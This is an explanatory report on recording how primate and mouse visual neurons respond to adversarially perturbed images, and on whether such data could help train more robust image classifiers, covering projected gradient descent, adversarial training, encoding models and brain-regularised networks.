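# Recording neural responses to adversarial stimuli in living brains

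## What does it mean to record a brain's response to an adversarial stimulus?

An adversarial stimulus is an input that someone has changed slightly, in a way chosen to disturb the system receiving it as much as possible. The idea comes from machine learning, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that accurate image classifiers could give a completely different answer after a change too faint for a person to see. Engineers now routinely test artificial networks with such inputs. Neuroscientists have rarely tested a living sensory system this way, although they have long had part of the equipment, electrodes that record neurons firing in the visual areas of a monkey's brain while the animal looks at a picture.

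In the simplest case, the experimenter shows a clean image, one with no perturbation, and counts the spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire) near an electrode, then repeats the count with an altered version of the image. The difference between the counts is the response to the perturbation. Making the altered image adversarial is difficult because a small random change usually has very little effect, and finding the most disruptive small change requires knowledge of the system that nobody yet has for a brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, treats the lack of this measurement as a bottleneck.

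### Perturbations in artificial networks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, optimised to alter the response of a chosen network, neuron or brain area. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They computed the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the error grows as each pixel value rises. They then raised every value with a positive gradient and lowered every value with a negative one, each by the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can encode. The picture looks the same, but the network's label changes from "panda" to "gibbon", as the caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

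Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that tiny changes to an input can have a large effect because they add up. Take a unit that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If every input moves by a tiny amount c in whichever direction increases the sum, the sum rises by c × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. If the inputs move by the same amount in random directions, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change grows only with the square root of n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of equal size, the chosen direction changes the sum about 388 times as much as a typical random one. Deep networks are not linear, and this argument may not fully explain their weakness, but it shows why the direction of a change can matter much more than its size.

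A search that uses the system's own gradients is a white-box attack. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack of its type. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean image plus a random change within the allowed size.
2. Compute the gradient of whatever the attack is meant to increase (a classifier's error, say, or a neuron's predicted firing rate) and move the image a short way along it.
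3. If the total change now exceeds the allowed size, pull the image back to the nearest point within the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat for many steps, then run the whole search again from other random starts and keep the best result.

The search is not guaranteed to find the true worst case, so every attack gives only a lower bound on how far a system can be pushed. Mądry's group ran the search from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images, and the final errors clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based searches would do little better.

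Engineers can also use the same search to defend a network. In adversarial training, they attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the perturbed images. Formally, this nests one search inside another. The inner search finds the perturbation that maximises the error, and the outer search finds the network settings that minimise this maximum. A network trained this way is called a robustified network. The protection is partial. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the error rate on perturbed images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

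Transfer is the effect on one system of a perturbation optimised on another. It tends to be weaker than the effect of a white-box attack, which is optimised on the target itself. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks on small colour photographs classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attack, and more than 64% when the perturbations came from a different network. Nobody can read gradients out of living tissue, so an image optimised on a model and then shown to a brain is a transfer attack. Comparing its effect with that of a white-box attack on an artificial network may therefore overstate the brain's robustness.

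### From the eye to IT cortex

Most of the relevant recordings come from the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes this pathway. Signals leave the retina, pass through a relay in the thalamus and reach V1, the first visual area of the cortex, at the back of the head. They then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to simple features such as edges at a particular angle. Neurons further along respond to shapes, textures and parts of objects, and many in IT keep their preference for an object when it moves, shrinks or turns. The typical delay is about 40 milliseconds near the start of the pathway and about 100 at the front of IT, according to slides from a Stanford course adapted from the same review.

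DiCarlo and colleagues describe the joint activity of many neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. In their account, recognition depends on which side of a boundary the point falls on. Information carried by this joint activity is called a population code. A perturbation could therefore change one neuron's activity a lot and still leave the point on the correct side, so a large effect at one electrode does not by itself mean that the animal sees something else.

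Kar and DiCarlo (2023), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, argue that rhesus macaques are useful to study because they recognise objects about as well as people do, have visual areas that correspond to human ones, and permit fine-grained recordings that are not feasible in humans. In a typical experiment, the monkey looks steadily at a dot while images appear for about a tenth of a second each, and small grids of electrodes in its cortex record the response. Each electrode contact, called a recording site, usually picks up spikes from several neighbouring neurons.

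Large datasets of this kind exist for clean images. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024) presents one in which seven monkeys were shown 8,233 different natural images, with more than 300,000 presentations over 109 sessions, recorded on 640 electrodes. Such a dataset is good for learning which images of people, animals and everyday objects a recording site responds to most strongly. It is much less useful for learning how the response changes when a single image is altered slightly, as it is by an adversarial perturbation.

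Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) define a measure called adversarial sensitivity in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. Write r(x) for a site's response to a clean image x, and δ for a perturbation no larger than ε. The sensitivity at x is the largest value of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| that any such δ produces. The site's overall sensitivity is the average of this over many images, divided by the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean images. A value of 1 means that, on average, the worst perturbation within ε changes the site's response by one such standard deviation. Because the measure has no units, it also works for an artificial neuron, whose output is an arbitrary number rather than a spike rate.

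The definition requires a maximum over all allowed perturbations, and finding one takes gradients. Researchers get them from an encoding model, which predicts neural responses from the stimulus. In a common design, a core turns the image into a large set of features, and a readout for each neuron or site predicts its response as a weighted sum of those features. The core may come from a network trained to classify photographs. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, took theirs from a robustified network and fitted readouts for IT sites, typically about ten, using responses to 10,000 or more natural images. The core can also be trained directly on neural data. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained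 one on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, and reused it for new animals. Researchers often call a large encoding model a digital twin.

Since the model is software, projected gradient descent works on it as on any other network. The experimenter attacks the model, then shows the resulting image to the animal. Only the second step produces evidence about the brain. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a study based on digital twins of monkey visual cortex, notes that a twin makes it possible to screen more than a million images per neuron, and lists as its main limitation that the responses are predictions, not recordings. A twin's predicted response to an adversarial image deserves extra caution, because the attack may have found a quirk of the model that the neuron does not share.

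### Four kinds of stimulus

People use "adversarial image" for several things that differ in what the search was trying to change.

Some images, such as the panda, are built to fool an artificial network. The search for these images doesn't involve a brain, so an experimenter who shows one to a monkey is testing transfer, which is whether the features that mislead the network also drive the animal's neurons. A null result means that the brain does not share this network's weaknesses, but it may still have others.

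Other images are built to disturb the activity of a recorded neuron or site. The search uses an encoding model to find an image that raises or lowers the firing rate. It does not optimize for a wrong label, so the image may fool no classifier and may look entirely normal to the animal.

Other images are built to change what a person reports, so the measured outcome is behaviour, such as pressing the "dog" button for a picture of a cat. One way to make these images is to use artificial networks. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elsayed and co-workers optimised images against a group of networks, then tested them on people who had little time to look and three categories to choose from. A changed report must have some cause in the brain, but it does not show which neurons changed their responses, and many neurons may respond very differently even when the report stays the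 same.

The control is random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation but with no chosen direction. If the noise changes a recording site's response as much as the optimised perturbation does, the site is sensitive to any disturbance of the picture, and the optimisation added nothing. The difference also matters in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on noisy images instead of adversarial ones, it still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial images.

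These labels describe how someone made the image. The experimenter chooses separately what to measure, and studies freely combine different kinds of images and measurements. Researchers can show an image built to fool a network to a monkey with electrodes in IT or to a person who responds on a keyboard, and "the brain resisted the attack" means something different in each case.

### How large is a perturbation?

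To compare perturbations across studies, this report uses their Euclidean (ℓ2) length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with all values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The perturbation size ε is the largest length allowed. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, changing every value by c gives a length of c × √150,528, or about 388 × c.

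Many papers state perturbation size in other ways. An ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to any single value, converts by the same rule, but the result is a maximum that a perturbation reaches only if every value changes by the full amount. A mean squared error of M on the 0–255 scale of image files corresponds to ε = 388 × √M / 255.

| Change to the image | ε |
|---|---|
| 65,025 values (43% of them) each move by 1/255 | 1.0 |
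| Every value moves by 1/255, as in the panda example | 1.5 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.73 |
| Mean squared error of 100 on the 0–255 scale | 15.2 |
| A pineapple replaces a goldfinch (Tramèr and colleagues) | 19 |
| Every value moves by 32/255 | 48.7 |
| The whole image turns from black to white | 388 |

The scale depends on resolution. A change of 8/255 in every value is ε = 12.2 at 224 by 224 pixels but only 1.7 at 32 by 32, so sizes from work on small images cannot be applied directly to larger ones. The scale is also a poor measure of how visible a change is. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows a photograph of a tennis ball and two altered versions. One differs from the original by 24.3 and looks almost identical to it. The other differs by 23.2, and a strawberry has replaced the ball.

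The pineapple in the table illustrates the same point. It comes from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which shows it beside random noise of equal length. The paper distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail. It can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the object has not changed, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the object has changed. Small perturbations can reveal only excessive sensitivity, but both failures are possible once ε is large enough to replace the object with a different one.

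The same holds for neurons, so results at ε = 1 and ε = 40 bear on different questions. At ε = 1 the picture is practically unchanged. Guo and colleagues showed people pairs of images in quick succession, each for a tenth of a second, and asked whether the two were identical. With perturbations of this size, designed for IT sites, people were right 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. An IT site that responds strongly to such a change is responding to something people can barely detect. At ε = 40 the perturbation can add part of another animal to the picture, so a strong response may be the correct response to new content. An experiment at that size can still show that a network's errors carry over to brains or to behaviour, provided that noise of the same size does not have the same effect and that someone has checked what the altered picture looks like to a person.

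## Why do robustness researchers want this measurement?

After more than a decade of work on defences, image classifiers are still easily fooled by changes that rarely mislead people. Some researchers therefore hope to make artificial networks more robust by training them on brain data. Mineault and colleagues argue that the field lacks recordings of how neurons respond to adversarial images, and needs them to get beyond proofs of concept.

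### How robust are image classifiers now?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that attacks every entry with the same four methods. One test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (ε = 1.7). The best network classifies 75.28% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 46% for the best network Mądry's group trained in 2017, which was tested against a different attack. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 categories, the limit is 4/255 (ε = 6.1 at 224 by 224 pixels) and the top score is 62.12%.

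Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. The top network on the ImageNet leaderboard classifies 78.80% of them correctly, compared with 91.0% for the best undefended network. On average, the defended ImageNet networks score 8.5 points below undefended networks of the same design. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress may have slowed, or fewer groups may be submitting networks.

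A score of 100% is probably the wrong target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a test in which people classified 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading network had misclassified. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. If they had classified the remaining 7,371 test images correctly, their overall score would have been about 90%, and the paper's projection for networks with ideal training data levels off near the same value. The best network on the leaderboard therefore trails people by about 15 points on this benchmark. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the attacked images were designed to fool the network, not them.

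Closing the gap with more computing power would probably require very large training runs. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust CIFAR networks already took about as much computation to train as the language model GPT-3.5, and human-level robustness on ImageNet is forecast to take several orders of magnitude more than GPT-4. They add that the weakness extends beyond vision, since adversarial inputs also work against language models and KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human.

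### The argument from brains to robust networks

The roadmap starts from the claim that brains resist adversarial inputs. Mineault and colleagues observe that an image counts as adversarial only because people see nothing wrong with it. They explain the difference between people and networks by distinguishing robust from non-robust features. Both help to tell a dog from a cat in ordinary photographs, but a non-robust feature, such as a faint texture that happens to accompany dogs, becomes unreliable once someone alters the image slightly. Non-robust features greatly outnumber robust ones, so a network that learns from labels alone is likely to pick them up. On this account, evolution has selected visual systems that generalise well.

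Strictly, the observation covers only images built to fool networks, not images optimised against a brain.

Robustness researchers also claim that training a network on neural recordings can give it the brain's resistance to adversarial stimuli. Neural responses contain information that a label with the right answer leaves out, such as which pictures the brain treats as similar. A network that learns to copy these similarities may come to rely on the same features as the brain.

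The last claim is that the recordings used for this purpose cover only clean images. The supply of data for clean images looks nearly adequate. Mineault and colleagues pooled results from ten studies to estimate how much recording an encoding model needs to capture 80% of the explainable variance in a neuron's responses, meaning the variance that is not random from one presentation to the next. The estimates were 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4. They assume that the test images resemble the training images, and adversarial images do not meet that condition.

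From these claims they identify "one bottleneck, the measurement of neural responses to adversarial stimuli". They recommend collecting the data in closed-loop experiments, where recorded responses determine which stimuli the animal sees next. Several groups have tried to find out how robust a network can become using only recordings of responses to unperturbed stimuli, which partly determines how much the missing data matter.

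### Training networks on clean recordings

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) recorded about 8,000 V1 neurons at a time in mice viewing 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each. Most photographs appeared only once, and a neuron's response to a single presentation is very noisy, so the researchers fitted an encoding model to the recordings and used its predictions.

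For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the predicted population responses were. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two response vectors, after subtracting the average response. It equals 1 when the patterns of activity match and falls towards −1 as they become opposite. They then trained a standard classifier, ResNet-18, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images while pushing it to reproduce the same similarities between the mouse photographs. The training minimised

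L = L_task + α × L_similarity

where L_task is the classification error, L_similarity is the mismatch between the network's similarities and the mouse's, and α sets how much the mismatch counts. The brain data thus served as a regulariser, an extra term that steers training towards some solutions and away from others.

Under the heaviest random noise, the brain-regularised network classified about 50% of images correctly, and the ordinary one about 20%. To measure adversarial robustness, Li and colleagues used projected gradient descent to search for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's classification of each of 1,000 images. The table gives the median size of these perturbations, measured as the largest change to any one pixel value. The exception is the figure for adversarial training, which they quote for comparison.

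| Training | Median smallest perturbation | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
| Matched to features of another network | 0.0028 | 0.71 |
| Matched to shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.77 |
| Matched to mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 | 7.4 |

The mouse data raised the threshold by 36%, while adversarial training raised it more than elevenfold. Even with the mouse data, a change of one step in an 8-bit image file was enough to fool the network on most images. Similarities shuffled so that they no longer matched the photographs produced more than half of the 36% gain, so much of the benefit came from having an extra constraint, whatever its content.

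Later work casts further doubt on how much the mouse brain contributed. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) finds a correlation of 0.83 between the V1-based similarities from this experiment and similarities computed directly from the pixels of the photographs. It proposes using the pixel similarities instead, which would make the recordings unnecessary for this kind of training.

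Monkeys have a visual system closer to the human one than mice do. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques that viewed 24,075 greyscale images. They trained a network to classify images and predict the V1 responses, using the same early layers for both tasks. On 9 of 14 kinds of image corruption, it was more accurate than a network trained only to classify. It improved on noise, blur and digital artefacts but not on simulated weather. Shuffling the responses removed the benefit, which is stronger evidence than the mouse experiment gave that it came from the neural data. However, the tests did not include adversarial attacks.

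In the same study, Safarani and colleagues tested whether robustness can be transferred through clean data at all. They made a network robust by training it on corrupted images, then used it to generate artificial neural responses to clean images. A second network that learned from these responses, and never saw a corrupted image, became almost as robust as the first in most of the tests. Responses to clean images can therefore transfer robustness, at least between artificial systems and when the responses contain no noise.

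In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques, at the far end of the visual pathway. They adjusted whole networks so that their late layers resembled the IT responses, while keeping their accuracy at recognising objects. The more a network resembled IT, the better it resisted attacks and the more its errors matched those of people. Using data from 188 neurons and 2,880 images, the main result, as listed by Mineault and colleagues, was a 20.9% gain in accuracy over the baseline under projected gradient descent that could change each pixel value by up to 0.001.

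That limit is about a quarter of one 8-bit step, and the ImageNet leaderboard allows changes 16 times as large. Dapello and colleagues also found that the gain carried over to images in a different style but not to object categories missing from the IT recordings. A general-purpose classifier would need recordings for very many categories, and the researchers call for larger neural datasets.

Most of these comparisons used an ordinary, undefended network as the baseline. Mineault and colleagues criticise this choice because anyone who needs a robust classifier would otherwise use adversarial training. The experiments show that clean recordings can help an undefended network a little, but not that they add anything to a defended one. Mineault and colleagues also knew of no large-scale attempt to train a network purely to imitate neural data and then attack it.

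### What a robust teacher can pass on

To examine that question without a brain, Mineault and colleagues ran simulations in which one artificial network, the teacher, stood in for the brain and another, the student, learned from it. They used MNIST-1D, a dataset of simple one-dimensional patterns that a computer can generate in any quantity. The procedure was as follows:

1. They gave the teacher, a small network with three hidden layers, adversarial training on a large amount of data.
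2. They trained one student on the teacher's labels alone.
3. They trained another student on the labels and also made it match the teacher's similarities between clean inputs, at each of three layers. This imitates training on brain recordings.
4. They trained further students adversarially, with and without the matching.
5. They attacked all the students.

With the smallest training set and attacks that could change each input value by at most 0.16, the student trained on labels alone classified 45% of attacked inputs correctly. Matching the teacher's similarities raised this to 62%, and adversarial training without matching raised it to 68%. Matching therefore achieved about three-quarters of the gain from adversarial training, even though it used no attacked inputs in training.

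Combining the two methods added at most 1 point to adversarial training alone. Mineault and colleagues argue that even 1 point is worthwhile, because gaining it by scaling up would take about twice as much computation. Brain recordings that halved the cost of training a very large network might pay for themselves. However, the estimate extrapolates from a toy dataset to large networks trained on photographs.

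The simulated teacher's activity also lacked the noise of real neurons. When the group repeated the exercise with CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit of matching shrank and finally disappeared. Li and colleagues had the same problem with mice, as their raw recordings did not give networks the resistance to random noise that the encoding model's predictions did. An encoding model can remove much of the noise, so its quality limits what a network can learn from the brain.

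These simulations support the claim that a robust system can pass on its robustness, but they support the bottleneck claim less directly. The rise from 45% to 62% came from matching the teacher on clean inputs, and the roadmap gives no figure for a student that also matched the teacher's responses to attacked inputs. Simulating such a student would take little compute and would provide an estimate of how much the missing recordings could add.

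### Uses for the missing recordings

Recordings of adversarial responses could tie encoding models' predictions to measured values where clean data give no guidance. Existing models need this. A conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, reports that every encoding model tested was highly sensitive to changes of at most 3/255 per pixel value, and often predicted very different brain responses to two nearly identical pictures. Adversarial training made the models less sensitive but worse at predicting brain data.

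Adversarial training of an encoding model runs into a problem that does not arise with a classifier. A perturbed picture of a dog still has the label "dog", so the classifier's target is known. An encoding model f needs the neuron's response to the perturbed image, r(x + δ), and should minimise

[f(x + δ) − r(x + δ)]²

Without a recording of the neuron's response to a perturbed image, the obvious substitute is r(x), its response to the clean image. Using r(x) assumes that the neuron ignores the perturbation, which is what the experiment is meant to test. If the neuron does respond to the perturbation, training on r(x) makes the model less sensitive to it than the brain is. Recording responses to even a modest number of perturbed images would show how far the assumption holds.

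The recordings could also help researchers choose between encoding models, many of which predict responses to clean images about equally well. In the same conference abstract, the models' sensitivity to attack varied far more than their accuracy, with a normalised variance of 0.025 for sensitivity and 0.002 for accuracy. Researchers need recordings to determine which models are right where their predictions differ.

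Brain scans give a partial answer. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses the responses of four people to 1,000 images, measured with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow. The study compares 14 pre-trained networks, as well as versions of one design given different amounts of adversarial training. It concludes that robustified networks, unlike standard ones, are sensitive to image changes in a brain-like way. But each point in such a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and Mineault and colleagues note that many different models fit scan data equally well. Electrode recordings of responses to the perturbed images themselves would be a stricter test.

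The last use is to find the mechanism that makes brains robust. If a perturbation strongly changes activity in V1 but hardly affects IT, something between them has damped it, and researchers would know where to look. Li and colleagues could not tell which aspect of the mouse data had helped their network, and called this the most important open question. Once engineers know the mechanism, they can build it into a network without further recordings, much as *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* puts a fixed model of V1 at the front of a classifier. Mineault and colleagues are more optimistic about this approach than about training on neural data, where they see only a narrow path to better robustness.

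As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a network on recorded responses to adversarial images, though some of the necessary recordings exist. Guo's and Gaziv's groups have recorded how neurons in monkey IT respond to optimised perturbations. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Prince and co-workers, in which images optimised on robustified networks controlled neurons more strongly than images optimised on ordinary ones. All of this work tests how well perturbations designed on a model work on neurons, and using the responses to train a more robust classifier would be a further step.

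### Objections

Adversarial training is the better choice for anyone who wants a robust classifier soon. It is more direct, needs no animals or electrodes, and did better than brain data in the mouse study and simulated brain data in the roadmap.

Adversarial training is still a partial remedy, as the leaderboard scores show, and it protects mainly against the type of change used in training. Li and colleagues point out that a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel can do badly when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels.

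Adversarial training also does not reliably make a network resemble the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measures whether two systems lean towards the same category on the same images. Its nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to macaque V4 and IT than ordinary networks were, although they were much less like the ordinary networks. This is compatible with the brain-scan result above, because a network can react to small changes in a brain-like way and still organise whole categories differently from the brain.

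Brains became robust by some route other than adversarial training, so recordings from them may contain information that adversarial training does not supply. The simulations could not test this, because the teacher was itself made robust by adversarial training, and the student could learn most of the same things that way. Brain recordings might add more than 1 point, or they might add nothing.

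A second objection comes from Guo and colleagues, who argue from their recordings that robustified networks may already be as robust as neurons in monkey IT. If so, engineers have less to learn from the brain than the roadmap assumes. That weakens the case for copying neural responses but strengthens the case for measuring them, because engineers would want to know about any such vulnerability in the neurons before training a network to reproduce it.

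Noisy recordings and too few image categories may limit the field as much as the lack of responses to perturbed images. The simulations suggest that noise alone can cancel the benefit of neural data, and the IT study found no benefit for categories outside its recordings. Recording time with an animal is limited, so each perturbed image replaces a clean one that could have reduced the noise or added a category. Nobody has measured which use of the time improves a network more.

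Mineault and colleagues name another bottleneck, large-scale psychophysics, which measures perception through people's judgements. Such experiments are much cheaper than recording from neurons. In one, Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images that pairs of robustified networks confidently placed in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". They asked people recruited online to choose between the two labels, and analysed the answers of 60 participants. At the stated rate of $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, the participants' pay came to roughly $250.

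The four networks used to make the images agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Their average had to be 50%, because each choice agrees with one network of the pair and contradicts the other, but one network could have stood out, and none did. Another 17 robustified networks that were not used to make the images agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people more often.

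The experiment exposed a fault in robustified networks without using neural data. If the aim is a classifier that decides as people do, human judgements are the most direct evidence of what it should do. They are less useful for the roadmap's purposes, because a button press gives only the final answer. It cannot serve as the basis for a model of V4 or show where the brain reduces the effect of a perturbation. Researchers still need judgements to interpret neural recordings when perturbations are large enough to change what a picture shows.

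## Why is the worst-case image for a brain hard to find?

The small change to an image that disturbs a neuron most depends on the gradient of the neuron's response with respect to the image. For an artificial network, software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as classifying a few pictures. A brain has no equivalent, and each spike count provides only one number about an image with 150,528 values.

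### How much a random change misses

Write g for the gradient of a neuron's response at a clean image, and δ for a perturbation of length ε. If the perturbation is small, the response changes by approximately

g · δ = ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and θ is the angle between g and δ. The change is largest when δ points straight along the gradient. Then cos θ is 1 and the response changes by ε × ‖g‖.

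In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The average absolute value of cos θ in n dimensions is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.0021 for 150,528 dimensions, so random noise has on average about 1/500 of the effect of the best perturbation of the same length. The ratio that follows from Goodfellow's argument, 388, is smaller because it uses the root-mean-square effect of noise, which is larger than the average. Both ratios hold only while the response is roughly linear. Strong noise can also drive a neuron in other ways, such as by adding contrast.

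Trying many random perturbations and keeping the best one hardly helps. About one random direction in 10,000 reaches 1% of the worst-case effect, and fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰ reaches 10%. The table compares random search with measuring the gradient value by value. It assumes a linear neuron that gives the same response every time and one picture every 200 milliseconds.

| Method | Pictures | Viewing time | Share of the worst-case effect |
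|---|---|---|---|
| One random perturbation | 1 | 0.2 seconds | 0.2% |
| Best of 1,000 random perturbations | 1,000 | 3.3 minutes | 0.9% |
| Best of a million random perturbations | 1,000,000 | 56 hours | 1.3% |
| Change each pixel value in turn, then combine the results | 150,528 | 8.4 hours | 100% |

Guo and colleagues think this is why neuroscientists long underestimated how sensitive neurons are to small image changes. In their recordings from monkey IT cortex, perturbations optimised on a model changed the responses significantly more than Gaussian noise of the same size did. The perturbations also changed the responses more than moving the image the same distance towards a picture from another category did.

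### Measuring the gradient value by value

Even the 8.4 hours in the last row of the table is longer than the five-hour sessions that Guo and colleagues ran, and it allows only one presentation per pixel value. A neuron's response varies between presentations, so a real experiment would need repeats. It would probably need a great many, because changing one value from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1, typically has only 1/388 of the effect of the best perturbation of that length.

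The measured gradient would also apply only to one image and others close to it. Projected gradient descent needs a new gradient after each step because the best direction changes as the image does. Guo's group used 100 steps in the attacks on their model. Measuring 100 gradients in the animal would take 35 days of uninterrupted viewing to attack a single picture, even without repeating any measurements.

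Experimenters can save some time by changing all the pixel values at once in random patterns and working out afterwards which ones mattered. A pattern can make a much larger total change to the image than a single pixel can, so it produces a larger signal. But the number of unknowns stays the same unless experimenters use coarser patterns and lose the fine detail.

### Attacking a model instead

The usual way round the problem is to attack an encoding model and show the resulting image to the animal. Call the perturbation that this attack finds δ_f, and the neuron's true average response r. Then

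|r(x + δ_f) − r(x)| ≤ the largest |r(x + δ) − r(x)| for any δ of length up to ε

because δ_f is only one of the perturbations that the right-hand side covers. The measured effect is a lower bound on the neuron's sensitivity. The two sides are equal only if the model's worst case is also the neuron's.

For small perturbations, the measured effect is again ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ, where θ is now the angle between the model's gradient and the neuron's. The length ‖g‖ reflects how sensitive the neuron is, and cos θ reflects how good the model is. The experiment measures only their product, scaled by ε, so a small effect could mean either that the neuron is robust or that the model is poor. For example, if the worst perturbation would change a neuron's firing by 50 spikes per second, and the model's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the neuron's, the attack changes firing by 5 spikes per second. An attack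 using a perfect model on a neuron that is ten times less sensitive would produce the same change.

An attack can also beat random noise and still fall far short of the worst case. Noise would change the sensitive neuron's firing by about 0.1 spikes per second. The poor model's attack changes it about 50 times as much but still misses 90% of the possible effect.

Comparing the model's prediction with the neuron's measured response gives a partial check. If the model predicts a change of 50 and the neuron's response changes by 5, the model is clearly wrong about that image. But even if the prediction is correct for that direction, the neuron may be more sensitive in another direction that the model doesn't capture.

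A strong effect is therefore much more informative than a weak one. If a neuron's firing changes a lot, and enough repeats have averaged out its normal variability, the neuron is sensitive, even if the model is bad. A weak effect is hard to interpret until someone has tried better models, because the neuron may be insensitive or the model may have failed to find the right image.

An experiment by Guo and colleagues provides direct evidence that the quality of the model matters this much. They refitted their model to new recordings after each day of the experiment, and the measured effect of perturbations with ε = 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. If the neurons had not become more sensitive in the meantime, as is likely, the second day's attacks had reached at most 37% of the worst-case effect, and a team that stopped there would have greatly overestimated the neurons'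 robustness. Nobody knows how much larger the effect would have been with a better model.

### Fourteen models that agree on clean images

If all good encoding models had similar gradients, the choice of model would matter little. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025), the brain-scan study mentioned earlier, tested whether they do. It used existing scans of people who had seen each of the 1,000 photographs three times. McNeal and Ratan Murty looked at three regions of the visual cortex that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes.

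The 14 standard networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on both images and text. For each network, person and region, the researchers chose the layer that best predicted the brain's responses and fitted a linear readout for every voxel, a small block of tissue that the scanner measures as one unit. They kept the networks fixed, fitted the readouts on 485 of the photographs and tested them on the other 515. They did the same with four robustified versions of one network, ResNet-50, trained at ε = 0.1, 1, 3 and 5.

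The models predicted responses to the test photographs about equally well. McNeal and Ratan Murty then attacked each model twice per image, once to raise the predicted response and once to lower it, and kept the larger change. They ran nearly two million attacks in all. The main comparisons used image changes of size ε = 5, which people could not detect in a pilot experiment.

All the standard models were highly sensitive, even at ε = 1, but to very different degrees. VGG16, an older convolutional network, was among the most sensitive, and BLIP2, a model trained on images and text, was the most stable. In one example, a barely visible perturbation to a face that should strongly activate the face region moved the model's prediction outside the range of its predictions for ordinary photographs. Shuffling the perturbation, which keeps its size but destroys its direction, removed nearly all the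 effect. The robustified versions of ResNet-50 were much more stable.

Models can agree on photographs and still have different gradients because the fitting data do not fully constrain them. A readout has a weight for every feature in the layer, often many thousands, and only 485 images to determine them. Hardly any two photographs differ only by faint noise, so the fit does not test how the model responds to it. The conference abstract *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* supports this explanation. When the same group used sparse readouts, which rely on few features, the models became up to 51% more robust by its measure and predicted the brain data as well as before. Part of the sensitivity therefore came from how the researchers fitted the readout and is not evidence about the brain.

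### Do the models share their sensitive directions?

Two equally sensitive models can be sensitive to different changes. To test for this, McNeal and Ratan Murty averaged the predicted response over the 50 most reliable voxels in each region, attacked each model with a single step of ε = 5, and gave the resulting image to all the other models. A single step follows the gradient at the clean image, so the test shows whether the models' gradients point the same way.

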